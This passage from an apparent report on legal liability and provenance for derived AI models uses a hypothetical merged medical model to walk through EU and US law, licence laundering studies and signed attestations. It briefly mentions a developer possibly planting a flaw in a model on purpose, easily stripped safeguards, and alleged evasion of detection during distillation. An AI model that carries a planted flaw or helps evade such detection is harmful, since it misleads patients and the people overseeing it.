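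These rules help the patient more with Dogwood's behaviour than with its ancestry. Article 9 applies to defendants, so the patient can't use it to get training records from an upstream developer without suing that developer. It also covers only evidence that the defendant has. A seller who never recorded Dogwood's parents may have nothing to disclose, and it is unclear whether the court could hold that against the seller. The directive doesn't presume a defect when a seller lacks lineage records, though such a presumption would give sellers a stronger reason to keep them.

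### Defences and time limits

Article 11 lets defendants avoid liability in several ways. The most useful defence for an upstream developer is to prove that the defect probably did not exist when the developer put its own product on the market. A component maker can also show that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect.

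The defence that a defect lay in a part the modifier did not affect suits machines better than neural networks. Someone who replaces a car's brakes can point out that the steering failed. Full fine-tuning may change any weight in the model, so there may be no unaffected part to point to. The fine-tuner's best evidence would be that the parent model already gave the same dangerous answer, although a court would have to accept that a behaviour counts as a "part".

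A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This argument is difficult for whoever made Dogwood, because researchers have already warned about the risks of fine-tuning and merging, and a test of the finished model might have revealed the bad doses.

The injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or within 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product.

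### National laws on the eve of the deadline

Member states must bring their laws into line with the EU Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December. A later correction fixed a one-day gap in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress.

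Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a patient in a state that passes its law late may have to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

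The directive leaves states little freedom to vary the rules, but some differences affect chains of models. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) compares the draft laws. Finland's draft omitted the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The German and Slovak drafts left out the special rule on recourse against small software firms. The German government considered that rule unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows agreements on recourse.

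The drafts also differ on disclosure. Denmark's let courts order a defendant to compile new documents from information it already holds, while Finland's limited disclosure orders to existing evidence. A Danish court could therefore order a seller to compile Dogwood's lineage from scattered training logs, but a Finnish court might only be able to obtain the logs. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier to invoke the presumptions for complex cases, and questions whether the directive permits that.

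### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who sue under national fault-based rules, where the claimant must show that someone acted wrongly. In some cases, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. For high-risk systems, courts could also have ordered companies that were not defendants to disclose evidence, if the claimant had already tried to get it from the defendant. This would have helped claimants when a long chain of developers was involved.

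The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A parliamentary debate on the subject in October 2026 split the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

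*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Kokalari also argued that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the withdrawal on reluctance among national governments and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive cover certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an earlier interview that fines punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

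The split is not strictly between left and right. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, lists Voss among the members who see gaps in the current law.

In the Dogwood case, the injured patient can already use the Product Liability Directive against the seller, so the withdrawal matters less than its critics suggest. It matters more for a claim against the clinic or a non-commercial developer, because the patient would have to prove fault without the help the withdrawn proposal offered. It also matters for people whose only loss is financial.

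### The American rules

The US has no general federal law on AI liability, so most claims depend on the relevant state's common law. To prove negligence, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. The outcome would depend on what Alder's developer could reasonably have foreseen and done about it.

Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must show that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, because of an error in manufacture, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. In many states, proving a design defect means showing that a reasonable, safer alternative was available. Strict liability normally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products, and American courts disagree on whether software is a product.

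A defendant further up the chain can argue that someone substantially changed the product after the defendant supplied it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design. In many other states, however, a manufacturer can still be liable for changes that it should have foreseen.

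New York later allowed for a different claim in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), in which a meat grinder injured a teenager after someone had removed its safety guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even if the removal defeats a claim that the design was defective. By analogy, a developer that knows people can cheaply strip its model's safeguards might have to warn of the consequences, although it would not be liable for the stripped model's design.

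The component-parts doctrine also protects suppliers. A supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in its component. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. A firm that sells ordinary steel, for example, does not have to check every machine its customers build. Alder's developer would argue that it likewise does not have to check everything others build from a general-purpose model.

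Manufacturers must also guard against misuse that they can reasonably foresee. They can foresee that some doctors will ask a general model about doses, but it is harder to foresee that a stranger will merge two fine-tunes, compress the result and sell it to a clinic.

### Cases and bills on upstream developers

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is an important early test. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot sued both the company and Google, alleging that Google had contributed to the underlying model. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also found it plausible that Google was liable as a component maker that had substantially participated in integrating its models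 into the app.

The court ruled only on the mother's allegations, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The alleged relationship was also unusually close, since Character's founders had come from Google and the two companies had a licensing deal. The ruling is therefore weak support for a claim against a developer that only posted its weights online. Cases such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 over another teenager's suicide, don't address whether a model's developer is liable for another company's product, because OpenAI both developed the model and ran the chatbot.

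California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so Alder's developer could blame Birch's developer.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer. The RISE Act would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. In a case like Dogwood, the RISE Act would leave more of the loss with the clinic.

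### The claim against each party

The seller is the patient's best target. In the EU, the patient needs to prove only that the clinic software was defective and caused the injury, and the presumptions make both easier to prove. The seller cannot blame its suppliers, because it is liable for the components it chose to include. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw, but that seems unlikely to work. In the US, the patient would claim both strict liability and negligence, in case the court decides that software is not a product. The seller would probably say that the doctor should have noticed the wrong dose. If the software had gone through premarket approval, the strictest federal route for medical devices, federal law would bar many of the patient's claims against the seller, but most medical software goes through a less strict route.

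A claim against the clinic depends mainly on fault, because the clinic used Dogwood but did not make or supply it, so the directive does not normally apply. The patient must show that the staff fell below the standard of reasonable medical practice. The clinic can argue that it used the tool sensibly and checked its answers as a competent clinic would. If the clinic fine-tuned the model itself, the directive applies, because it also covers those who develop products for their own use.

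A separate firm that merged Birch and Cedar would be a component maker under EU law. The patient would have to show that the merged model was defective and made the clinic software defective. The firm could argue that the seller's instructions or the software's design caused the problem, for example if the seller had removed a check on maximum doses. American law leads to much the same result. The firm would have difficulty using the substantial-change defence unless somebody else had quantised the model.

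Birch's developer supplied a medical model, so it cannot easily claim that it did not foresee medical use. The patient must still link the bad advice to Birch. The developer would naturally argue that Birch answered safely on its own and that the merge made its answers unsafe. In the US, the developer could also argue that the merge was a substantial change.

Cedar's developer might be liable for the same reasons, if anyone could identify them. If the developer was a hobbyist who released Cedar for free, the directive doesn't apply, and American strict liability probably doesn't either. The patient could still allege negligence, or a more serious wrong if the developer planted the flaw on purpose.

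Alder's developer is the most remote. The patient can recover from it under the directive only if Alder was released commercially with a defect that was still present in Dogwood. It is also unclear whether Alder is legally a component of Dogwood, since a merge leaves no intact copy of it, although components include raw materials and Alder's weights in Dogwood are rather like flour in bread. In the US, Alder's developer could rely on both the component-parts doctrine and the substantial-change defence, so a claim based on a flaw in Alder itself would be stronger than one based on how others used it.

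### The lineage facts that matter

If investigators have every version of the model, they can test each one on the patient's case and find the first that gives the dangerous advice. The results would do more to settle who should pay than any argument about legal doctrine.

| First version to give the dangerous advice | Who would probably bear the cost in the EU |
|---|---|
| Alder | Alder's developer, if it released Alder commercially; otherwise mainly the seller |
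| Birch | Birch's developer, unless it has a valid recourse waiver |
| Cedar | The seller, unless somebody identifies a commercial developer |
| The merged model | Whoever merged Birch and Cedar |
| The quantised model | Whoever quantised it |

Real results may be less clear. Alder might give the bad dose in 1% of tests, Birch in 5% and Dogwood in 30%. The court would then have to decide which models were defective, and several parties might share the cost. The test also requires the exact ancestor models. If Alder's developer has since replaced the file, a safe answer from the current version doesn't show whether the version Birch's developer used was safe.

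The date a model went on the market can change which law applies. Suppose Alder went on the market in June 2026 and Dogwood in March 2027. The new directive covers the claim against Dogwood's seller, but the 1985 rules would probably govern the claim against Alder's developer, who could argue that software was not a product under those rules. The ten-year limits would also run out in June 2036 for Alder and March 2037 for Dogwood.

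Liability also depends on how one model was derived from another. If Birch's developer had distilled Birch from another company's model without copying any weights, that model would look more like a tool used to make the product than a component of it, and a claim against the other company under the directive would be much weaker.

### When one party is anonymous or insolvent

Suppose the patient's loss is €600,000 and a court attributes 50% of the responsibility to the seller, who also did the merging, 30% to Birch's developer and 20% to Cedar's. Under the directive, the patient can collect the whole €600,000 from the seller. The seller can then recover €180,000 from Birch's developer, but it can't recover the other €120,000 because Cedar's source is unknown. It ends up paying €420,000.

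If the seller is insolvent, the patient can claim the full €600,000 from Birch's developer, provided that Birch was defective and its developer supplied it commercially. The directive puts the risk of insolvency on the liable companies instead of the injured person, which is harsh on a developer with 30% of the responsibility. If the flaw came only from Cedar or from the merge, Birch's developer owes nothing. The patient is then left with a negligence claim against the clinic or a public compensation scheme, which Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to set up.

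Many American states have limited joint liability. In Florida, for example, each defendant generally pays only its own share, and a jury can assign a share to someone who is not in court. With the same percentages and a loss of $600,000, the patient would not recover the $120,000 assigned to Cedar's developer. If the seller were also insolvent, the patient would receive only $180,000. In a state like Florida, the patient therefore bears the loss of an anonymous upstream developer's share, whereas in the EU the seller mostly does.

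If the injured person can't identify a liable company in the EU, Article 8(3) allows them to ask any distributor of the product to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within a month becomes liable itself. This encourages distributors to record who supplied each product, but it doesn't require anyone to know which models went into it.

### Should upstream developers pay?

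The argument against upstream liability is strongest for developers who release weights for free. They earn nothing from each copy, don't know who is using it and can't recall it. They can't limit their liability to injured strangers by contract, and the directive does not let member states cap it. Joint liability could also make them pay all the damages for an accident to which they contributed only a little. A cautious developer might respond by keeping its weights private. Germany exempts non-commercial open-source software for a similar reason. heise online's *Update for liability law* describes the exemption as a way to prevent incalculable liability risks from stifling innovation in the community.

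One argument for upstream liability is that small downstream firms may be unable to pay for serious injuries, and some developers are anonymous. Without it, the injured person bears the loss in these cases. A flaw in a popular base model may also spread to hundreds of derivatives. The base model's developer can often fix the flaw more cheaply than all the fine-tuners can, but has less reason to do so if it never pays for the harm.

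Neither argument has much direct evidence yet, since no court has applied the new directive to a model. The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of upstream liability, so they conflict less than they seem to. Making Alder's developer pay for harm caused by other people's changes to Alder would probably discourage open release, and would not make Alder much safer. It is more reasonable to make the developer pay for dangerous flaws that were already in Alder, at least if it released Alder as part of its business, since it could have tested for them.

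The directive comes close to this if courts don't treat an open licence as consent to every modification. It exempts hobbyists and makes the company that sells the finished product liable for what the hobbyists contributed. The remaining gap is that some sellers can't pay. Compulsory insurance for companies that sell AI products in areas such as medicine would fill much of that gap without burdening people who release models for free. The directive doesn't require this, but the Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030. Insurers would have their own reasons to ask what a model was made from before setting a price.

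## How much ancestry and licensing information survives today

An insurer that wanted to know what went into Dogwood would probably start with Hugging Face, where developers publish most open derivatives. The site lets uploaders state a model's parent and licence, but many leave one or both blank, and some replace the parent's licence with a looser one.

### Declaring a parent on Hugging Face

Uploaders describe their models in a file called a model card. The card can begin with a header of structured fields, including base_model, which names the parent, or parents for a merge. Tags on the model's page then identify the parent and the type of link, such as fine-tune or quantisation. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from these tags.

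Declaring a model's parent is voluntary, and a full fine-tune works just as well without the declaration. In ordinary software, a programmer who relies on someone else's package normally has to name it in a file that the installation tool reads, or the program won't run. Getting the software to work therefore also produces a list of its dependencies. Among model derivatives, only adapters come close to this, because they need the parent's weights to be useful.

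Software records some ancestry automatically. A language model usually comes with a configuration file, which may contain the name or location of the model its developer started from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined the configuration files and card headers of 317,133 language models and found such a pointer for 93.5% of them. Many of the pointers were unusable, including some that gave only a temporary folder on the developer's own computer. After discarding these and any parents outside their sample, the researchers had 150,951 parent-child pairs, fewer than half the number of models. Some of the other models are presumably base models, which have no parent. An uploader can also edit or delete the pointer before publishing.

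### Missing cards and missing methods

Of the 1.86 million models in Laufer and colleagues' dataset, 67% had a model card, and the median card was about 240 words long. Nearly all models with a recorded parent or child had a card, so most models without one have no known relatives. Some of these are probably abandoned experiments. Others may be derivatives whose makers didn't declare a parent model, and there is no way to tell the two apart from the data.

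Derivatives also had shorter model cards, on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card can be enough, since someone who uploads a quantised copy of Alder can reasonably refer readers to Alder's card for details. This works only if the uploader names Alder and Alder's page stays online.

Many uploaders also don't state how they made their models. Ajibode and colleagues searched configuration files, tags and model names for words such as "lora", "4bit" and "merged", and found no method for 52.7% of their 317,133 models. That figure probably overstates the problem in one respect, since a model trained from scratch has no derivation method to state. But the researchers had excluded about 533,000 models that lacked a task tag, and those obscure models probably have worse documentation.

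They then trained classifiers to predict the missing methods. On average, a child model's configuration file keeps 98% of the named settings in its parent's file, so the few differences help identify the method used. For example, a new setting for the number of bits per weight suggests quantisation. Adding the predicted methods increased the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788, a little over four times as many. The paper calls this a 75.9% expansion, but that figure is the newly traceable chains' share of the new total (99,993 out of 131,788).

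The increase comes from labeling the method used at each step between parent and child models. The researchers already had the parent-child links, so the increase does not represent 100,000 newly discovered connections. The labels are predictions, and the classifiers produce them for every model, however weak the evidence. A derivative with no declared parent is still missing from the completed chains.

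Licence information has similar gaps. The researchers found an explicit licence for only 41% of the models. Predicting the missing licences more than doubled the number of licence chains, from 60,965 to 131,356, but the share of distinct licence sequences containing a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. If the predictions are about right, many conflicts go unseen because labels are missing, but conflicts are not much more common in the chains with missing labels than in the visible ones.

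### How licences try to bind later holders

A developer who wants conditions to follow a model usually includes a pass-through clause in its licence. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a licence for Google's Gemma models, which requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement. The agreement also bans certain uses. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such requirements are common in licences written for machine learning. Application developers can put their own code under another licence, but must still include the model's original terms.

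Older kinds of licence have pass-through conditions too. Copyleft and share-alike licences require people who distribute derivatives to use the same terms. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use, but require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the licence text and copyright notice.

Whether these clauses bind a remote holder depends on whether the developer can rely on copyright or only on contract. A contract binds the parties who agreed to it. If Birch's maker accepts Alder's licence and then publishes Birch without passing on the terms, Alder's developer can sue Birch's maker for breach of contract. But it has no contract with the software seller who later downloads Birch. Even a link to the terms might not bind the seller. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026)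 notes that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had actual or constructive notice of them.

Copying a protected work without permission is normally infringement, even if the copier never agreed to anything, so the copyright owner can grant permission on conditions and sue anyone who copies the work without meeting them. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

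But this works only if copyright protects the thing copied, and it is doubtful that copyright protects weights. Copyright generally requires human authorship, and an automated training process produces the weights. Chae and colleagues consider weights less likely than source code to qualify, although there is no settled precedent. If copyright does protect weights, Alder's developer could have a claim against the seller, even though the seller never saw the licence; otherwise, the developer may have a claim only against Birch's maker. Trade secret law would be little help, because Alder's weights are public.

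Distillation is even harder to control through a licence. A licence can define derivatives to include models trained on the original's outputs, but those outputs may not be protected by copyright either, and the new model contains none of the original's weights. In that case, the restriction binds only those who agreed to it.

Developers sometimes release models under licences that omit their own usage conditions. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache-2.0, which grants broad rights and does not restrict use. The Qwen model cards that Chae and colleagues examined did not mention the policy, so a user could reasonably rely on the licence without learning that the policy existed.

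A host can make licence terms easier to enforce as a contract by requiring everyone to accept them before downloading. This creates an agreement with each person who downloads from that page, but someone who gets a quantised copy from another account may not have agreed to anything.

### Licence laundering

Restrictive licence terms often disappear before any dispute over enforcing them arises. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed across 15% of 320,065 parent-child links, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. The Gemma licence, for example, most often became Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains its restrictions on use.

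If each link independently had a 15% chance of a licence change, only about 44% of five-link chains would keep one licence throughout. This is a rough illustration, since changes are probably more common under some licences than others. Some changes are legitimate. A developer can relicense its own model, and someone who fine-tunes an MIT-licensed model can generally release the result under stricter terms.

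Licence laundering is the loss or replacement of licence obligations as people pass on a dataset or model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it across 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset, through a model on Hugging Face, to an application on GitHub. The researchers relied on the training data that each model's uploader declared, then searched GitHub for code that loaded the model.

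Of the chains studied, 62.3% passed through at least one item with no declared licence. By default, the owner of such an item keeps all rights to it. Yet 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset continued to a model with a definite licence, so the model's users saw a clear licence although the dataset had none. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of these cases. One was ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled pictures, which led to 243 models and 1,709 applications. Clarifying the rights to a few dozen popular datasets could therefore do more good than pursuing thousands of model developers.

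In the 87,639 chains where every item had a declared licence, the researchers checked whether the dataset's type of licence reached the application. Permissive terms did 95.1% of the time, but every category with stronger obligations did less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for example, applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains but to the application in only 739 of them (4.7%). Much of the loss occurred between dataset and model, a step that only 0.9% of copyleft terms survived.

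Licences written for machine learning were kept more often at that step but mostly dropped at the next. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a licence that restricts its uses. Of the 321 applications built on it that declared a licence, 314 did not keep StarCoder's type of licence.

The 95.1% figure is weaker evidence of careful record-keeping than it may seem. In Jewitt and colleagues' earlier audit, 90.6% of the licences found in GitHub projects were permissive, so a chain that starts with permissive terms will usually end with them, even if the application's developer never looked at the dataset. The low survival rates of the other categories are more informative, but they don't measure violations. A model trained on a share-alike dataset may not legally be a derivative of it, and an American court has held that some training on copyrighted books is fair use. A developer may also license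 the application's own code under MIT while respecting the model's terms elsewhere in the project.

The earlier audit found that 35.5% of transitions from model to application dropped restrictive clauses by using permissive terms. The researchers also built a tool that could recommend a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications. This suggests that many developers chose the wrong licence through carelessness or confusion, and that relatively few faced terms they could not reconcile.

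Licence laundering can be expensive for people who rely on a permissive label. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence that the books' owners had never granted. Developers trained models on it and released them under their own terms. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Liability depended on where the copies came from, as Jewitt and colleagues point out, so a permissive label further down the chain could not remove it.

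### Permissive labels without the licence

Even when the licence label stays the same along a chain, projects may not meet the licence's obligations. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined chains in which the dataset, model and application all had one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). It checked whether each project contained the full licence text and a copyright notice.

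| Type of item | Number checked | Has both licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

The licence text alone was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. The difference between GitHub and Hugging Face suggests that habits and tools matter a lot, since many developers presumably use both. GitHub users have a long-standing convention of putting a licence file in the main folder. On Hugging Face, an uploader can select a licence in the card's header without including its text.

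The researchers argue that this leaves users in legal doubt, because the missing text contains the permission and its conditions. That seems somewhat too pessimistic when the uploader owns the model, since someone who labels their own work "MIT" would have trouble persuading a court that they hadn't meant to permit its use. The missing copyright notice is a more practical problem, because it leaves the next developer with no credit to preserve.

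Downstream developers often drop attribution notices even when upstream developers supply them. Only 27.6% of models trained on fully documented datasets kept the dataset's notice, and only 5.75% of applications using properly documented models kept the model's notice. For tracing ancestry, this loss may matter more than the legal uncertainty, because a preserved notice would identify at least one earlier owner even if nobody had filled in the parent field.

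### What the samples cannot show

These studies rely on what uploaders choose to report, so they can't show what share of derivatives have an undeclared parent or how often a declared parent is false. Estimating the undeclared share would require a random sample of models and an independent way to find their ancestors, such as statistical tests on the weights.

The studies of whole chains are narrower still. Only about 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the laundering study had to leave out the rest. Jewitt and colleagues say the effect of this is unclear, because developers who disclose their data could be either more or less careful about licences than those who don't. If they are more careful, as seems likely, the true rates of laundering are higher than the study found. The sample also favours popular models and datasets.

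Popular models are more likely to have basic documentation. Chae and colleagues reviewed the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence. Among these models, however, download counts barely predicted how thoroughly a developer documented safety and governance, and the developer's identity mattered more. Most of the gaps are in obscure models such as Cedar, so a reader who checks only famous models could easily conclude that missing documentation is a minor problem.

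Even a long, careful model card can omit important ancestry. Developers often train a model on another model's text or use another model to judge its answers. Chae and colleagues report that developers rarely disclose these practices in a standard way, and call the result a hidden heritage problem. They worry that users can't tell whether, for example, a model's way of refusing requests came from its own developer or from somebody else's system.

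### Disputes over undisclosed ancestors

Public repositories also reveal little about commercial products whose weights stay private. Cursor, for example, sold Composer 2 without naming its base, Moonshot's Chinese open model Kimi. Cursor had Moonshot's permission, but customers who had to avoid certain suppliers or wanted to check for inherited flaws would still have needed to know about Kimi.

Companies also use Chinese models in less direct ways. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, had used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A record limited to copied weights would omit this link.

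In the most prominent recent dispute, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said on 22 July 2026 that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its new Kimi K3 model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026), Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

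Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts also criticised the accusation. They said officials had offered no evidence, and that distillation isn't intellectual property theft because a model's outputs are not copyrighted.

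Xian's timeline is good evidence against K3 being essentially a copy of Fable, because a developer could hardly have done most of the training for such a large model in two weeks. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's outputs, since a developer can add a short round of fine-tuning near the end. It also doesn't address distillation from earlier Claude models.

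China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the ministry's position that Chinese companies had not distilled American models and that distillation was widespread in both countries anyway. The second point is fair, and Kratsios himself called some distillation legitimate, but the disagreement is over covert use of a competitor's model against its terms.

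In February 2026, before K3 existed, Anthropic similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models, according to a Fortune (2026) profile of Moonshot's founder. Beijing called such claims "groundless". An earlier Fortune (2026) article says the labs allegedly bought access through resellers, one of which ran tens of thousands of accounts at once. If so, the companies that agreed to Anthropic's terms may not have been the ones that trained on Claude's answers, which would make a contract claim against the labs harder.

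More allegations followed in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. This makes it more plausible that somebody distilled the newest models, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that on 30 September OpenAI too accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. A second accuser strengthens the case somewhat, though OpenAI also competes with Moonshot.

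Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the accusation is true. Even if it were, K3's weights would not contain a copy of Fable's, and comparing the two models' answers can provide only indirect evidence. The best evidence would be Moonshot's training records and the American companies' account logs, which each side has reasons to keep private.

Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of silently forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. If so, those customers were using Claude itself rather than a derivative of it, which no record of Kimi's ancestry would reveal.

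## Signed records of how a model was made

If Moonshot published its training records to show that it hadn't distilled Fable, outsiders would have to trust that nobody had edited them first. Software developers have ways of making such edits visible, and a few model developers have started using them. The developer identifies the exact files, signs a statement about how it made them, and enters the statement in a public log.

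### From file to log entry

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces 256 bits from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A model usually comes as several files, so the maker lists each file and its hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.

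The maker then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed it, and that nobody has changed the manifest or the files since.

This identifies the finished model but not its ancestry. To record its ancestry, the maker needs an attestation, a signed statement about how it produced the file. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a statement in the common in-toto format has one or more subjects (here, the model files and their hashes), a type, and a claim. SLSA, a scheme for recording how developers build software, uses this format to name the builder, the settings and the hashes of everything that went into the build. A model's maker can name the parent model, the training data and the training process in the same way.

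Finally, the maker sends the attestation to an append-only log, which returns a receipt. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for such logs. A typical log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains that depends on every entry. A receipt needs only enough hashes to recompute the final one from the maker's entry, which means three for a log of eight entries or 20 for a log of about a million. If the operator later alters an entry, the final hash no longer matches the one that earlier users saved.

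The receipt shows that the statement existed by a certain time, but not when training took place. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends logging the hashes of the training data before training begins, so the developer can't rewrite the list afterwards.

### Records for Birch and Dogwood

A simplified record for Birch, with invented and shortened hashes, might look like this:

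```
Output      birch.safetensors     sha256 4e1b…9a70
Parent      alder.safetensors     sha256 a71c…03d2
Process     fine-tune, 48 billion tokens, 2×10²² FLOP
Code        train.py              sha256 19d6…7b1f
Data        medical-text-v3       sha256 88f0…c45e
Signer      release@birch-health.example
Log entry   14 October 2026, 14:06 UTC
```

Dogwood needs two steps, because its maker merged the parents before quantising the result:

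```
Step 1      merge
Output      merged.safetensors    sha256 7d3e…f208
Parent      birch.safetensors     sha256 4e1b…9a70   share 0.6
Parent      cedar.safetensors     sha256 e5b2…6c13   share 0.4

Step 2      quantisation to 4 bits
Output      dogwood.gguf          sha256 c09a…51ee
Input       merged.safetensors    sha256 7d3e…f208
Settings    tool, build, recipe   sha256 03ac…e81b
Calibration calibration.dat       sha256 b6f4…2d97
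Signer      models@clinic-software.example
Log entry   2 March 2027, 09:30 UTC
```

Birch's hash is the same in both records, so a reader can follow Dogwood back through Birch to Alder. Cedar's anonymous maker published no record, so the records don't show that Cedar also came from Alder. If Cedar's page disappears, investigators can still use Cedar's hash to check whether a surviving copy is the one that went into Dogwood, and then test that copy on the injured patient's case.

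| Part of the record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This is exactly the file that the record describes | Where the file came from, and whether an edited copy is related to it |
| Signature | Somebody with this key signed this exact record | Whether the record is true, and who controls the key |
| Attestation | The signer declared these parents, data and process | Whether the declaration is complete and correct |
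| Log receipt | The record existed by this time | When training took place, and what the maker never logged |

### False records with valid signatures

If Dogwood's seller leaves Cedar out of the record, every hash, signature and receipt still passes its check, and nothing in the record shows the gap. To discover the omission, somebody would need to test the model's weights, or repeat the merge and find that the declared inputs don't produce the declared output.

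An honest signer can also be wrong. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malware into the company's software before the company signed it, so the infected version had a valid signature. Customers should still scan a signed model for malware.

Signers may also disagree about what counts as a parent. A developer who thinks only copied weights count could leave out a teacher model in good faith. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, a published set of definitions, counts distillation as descent but not shared architecture or training data. Under these rules, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are unrelated, because Meta trained each from scratch. A record is more useful if the signer states which definition they used.

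Anyone who steals a private signing key can sign anything as its owner. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by issuing short-lived keys tied to an existing account, such as an email login, and recording each signature in a public log. An attacker could still take over the account, but the owner can watch the log for signatures they didn't make. After a theft, records with log receipts from before the theft remain credible.

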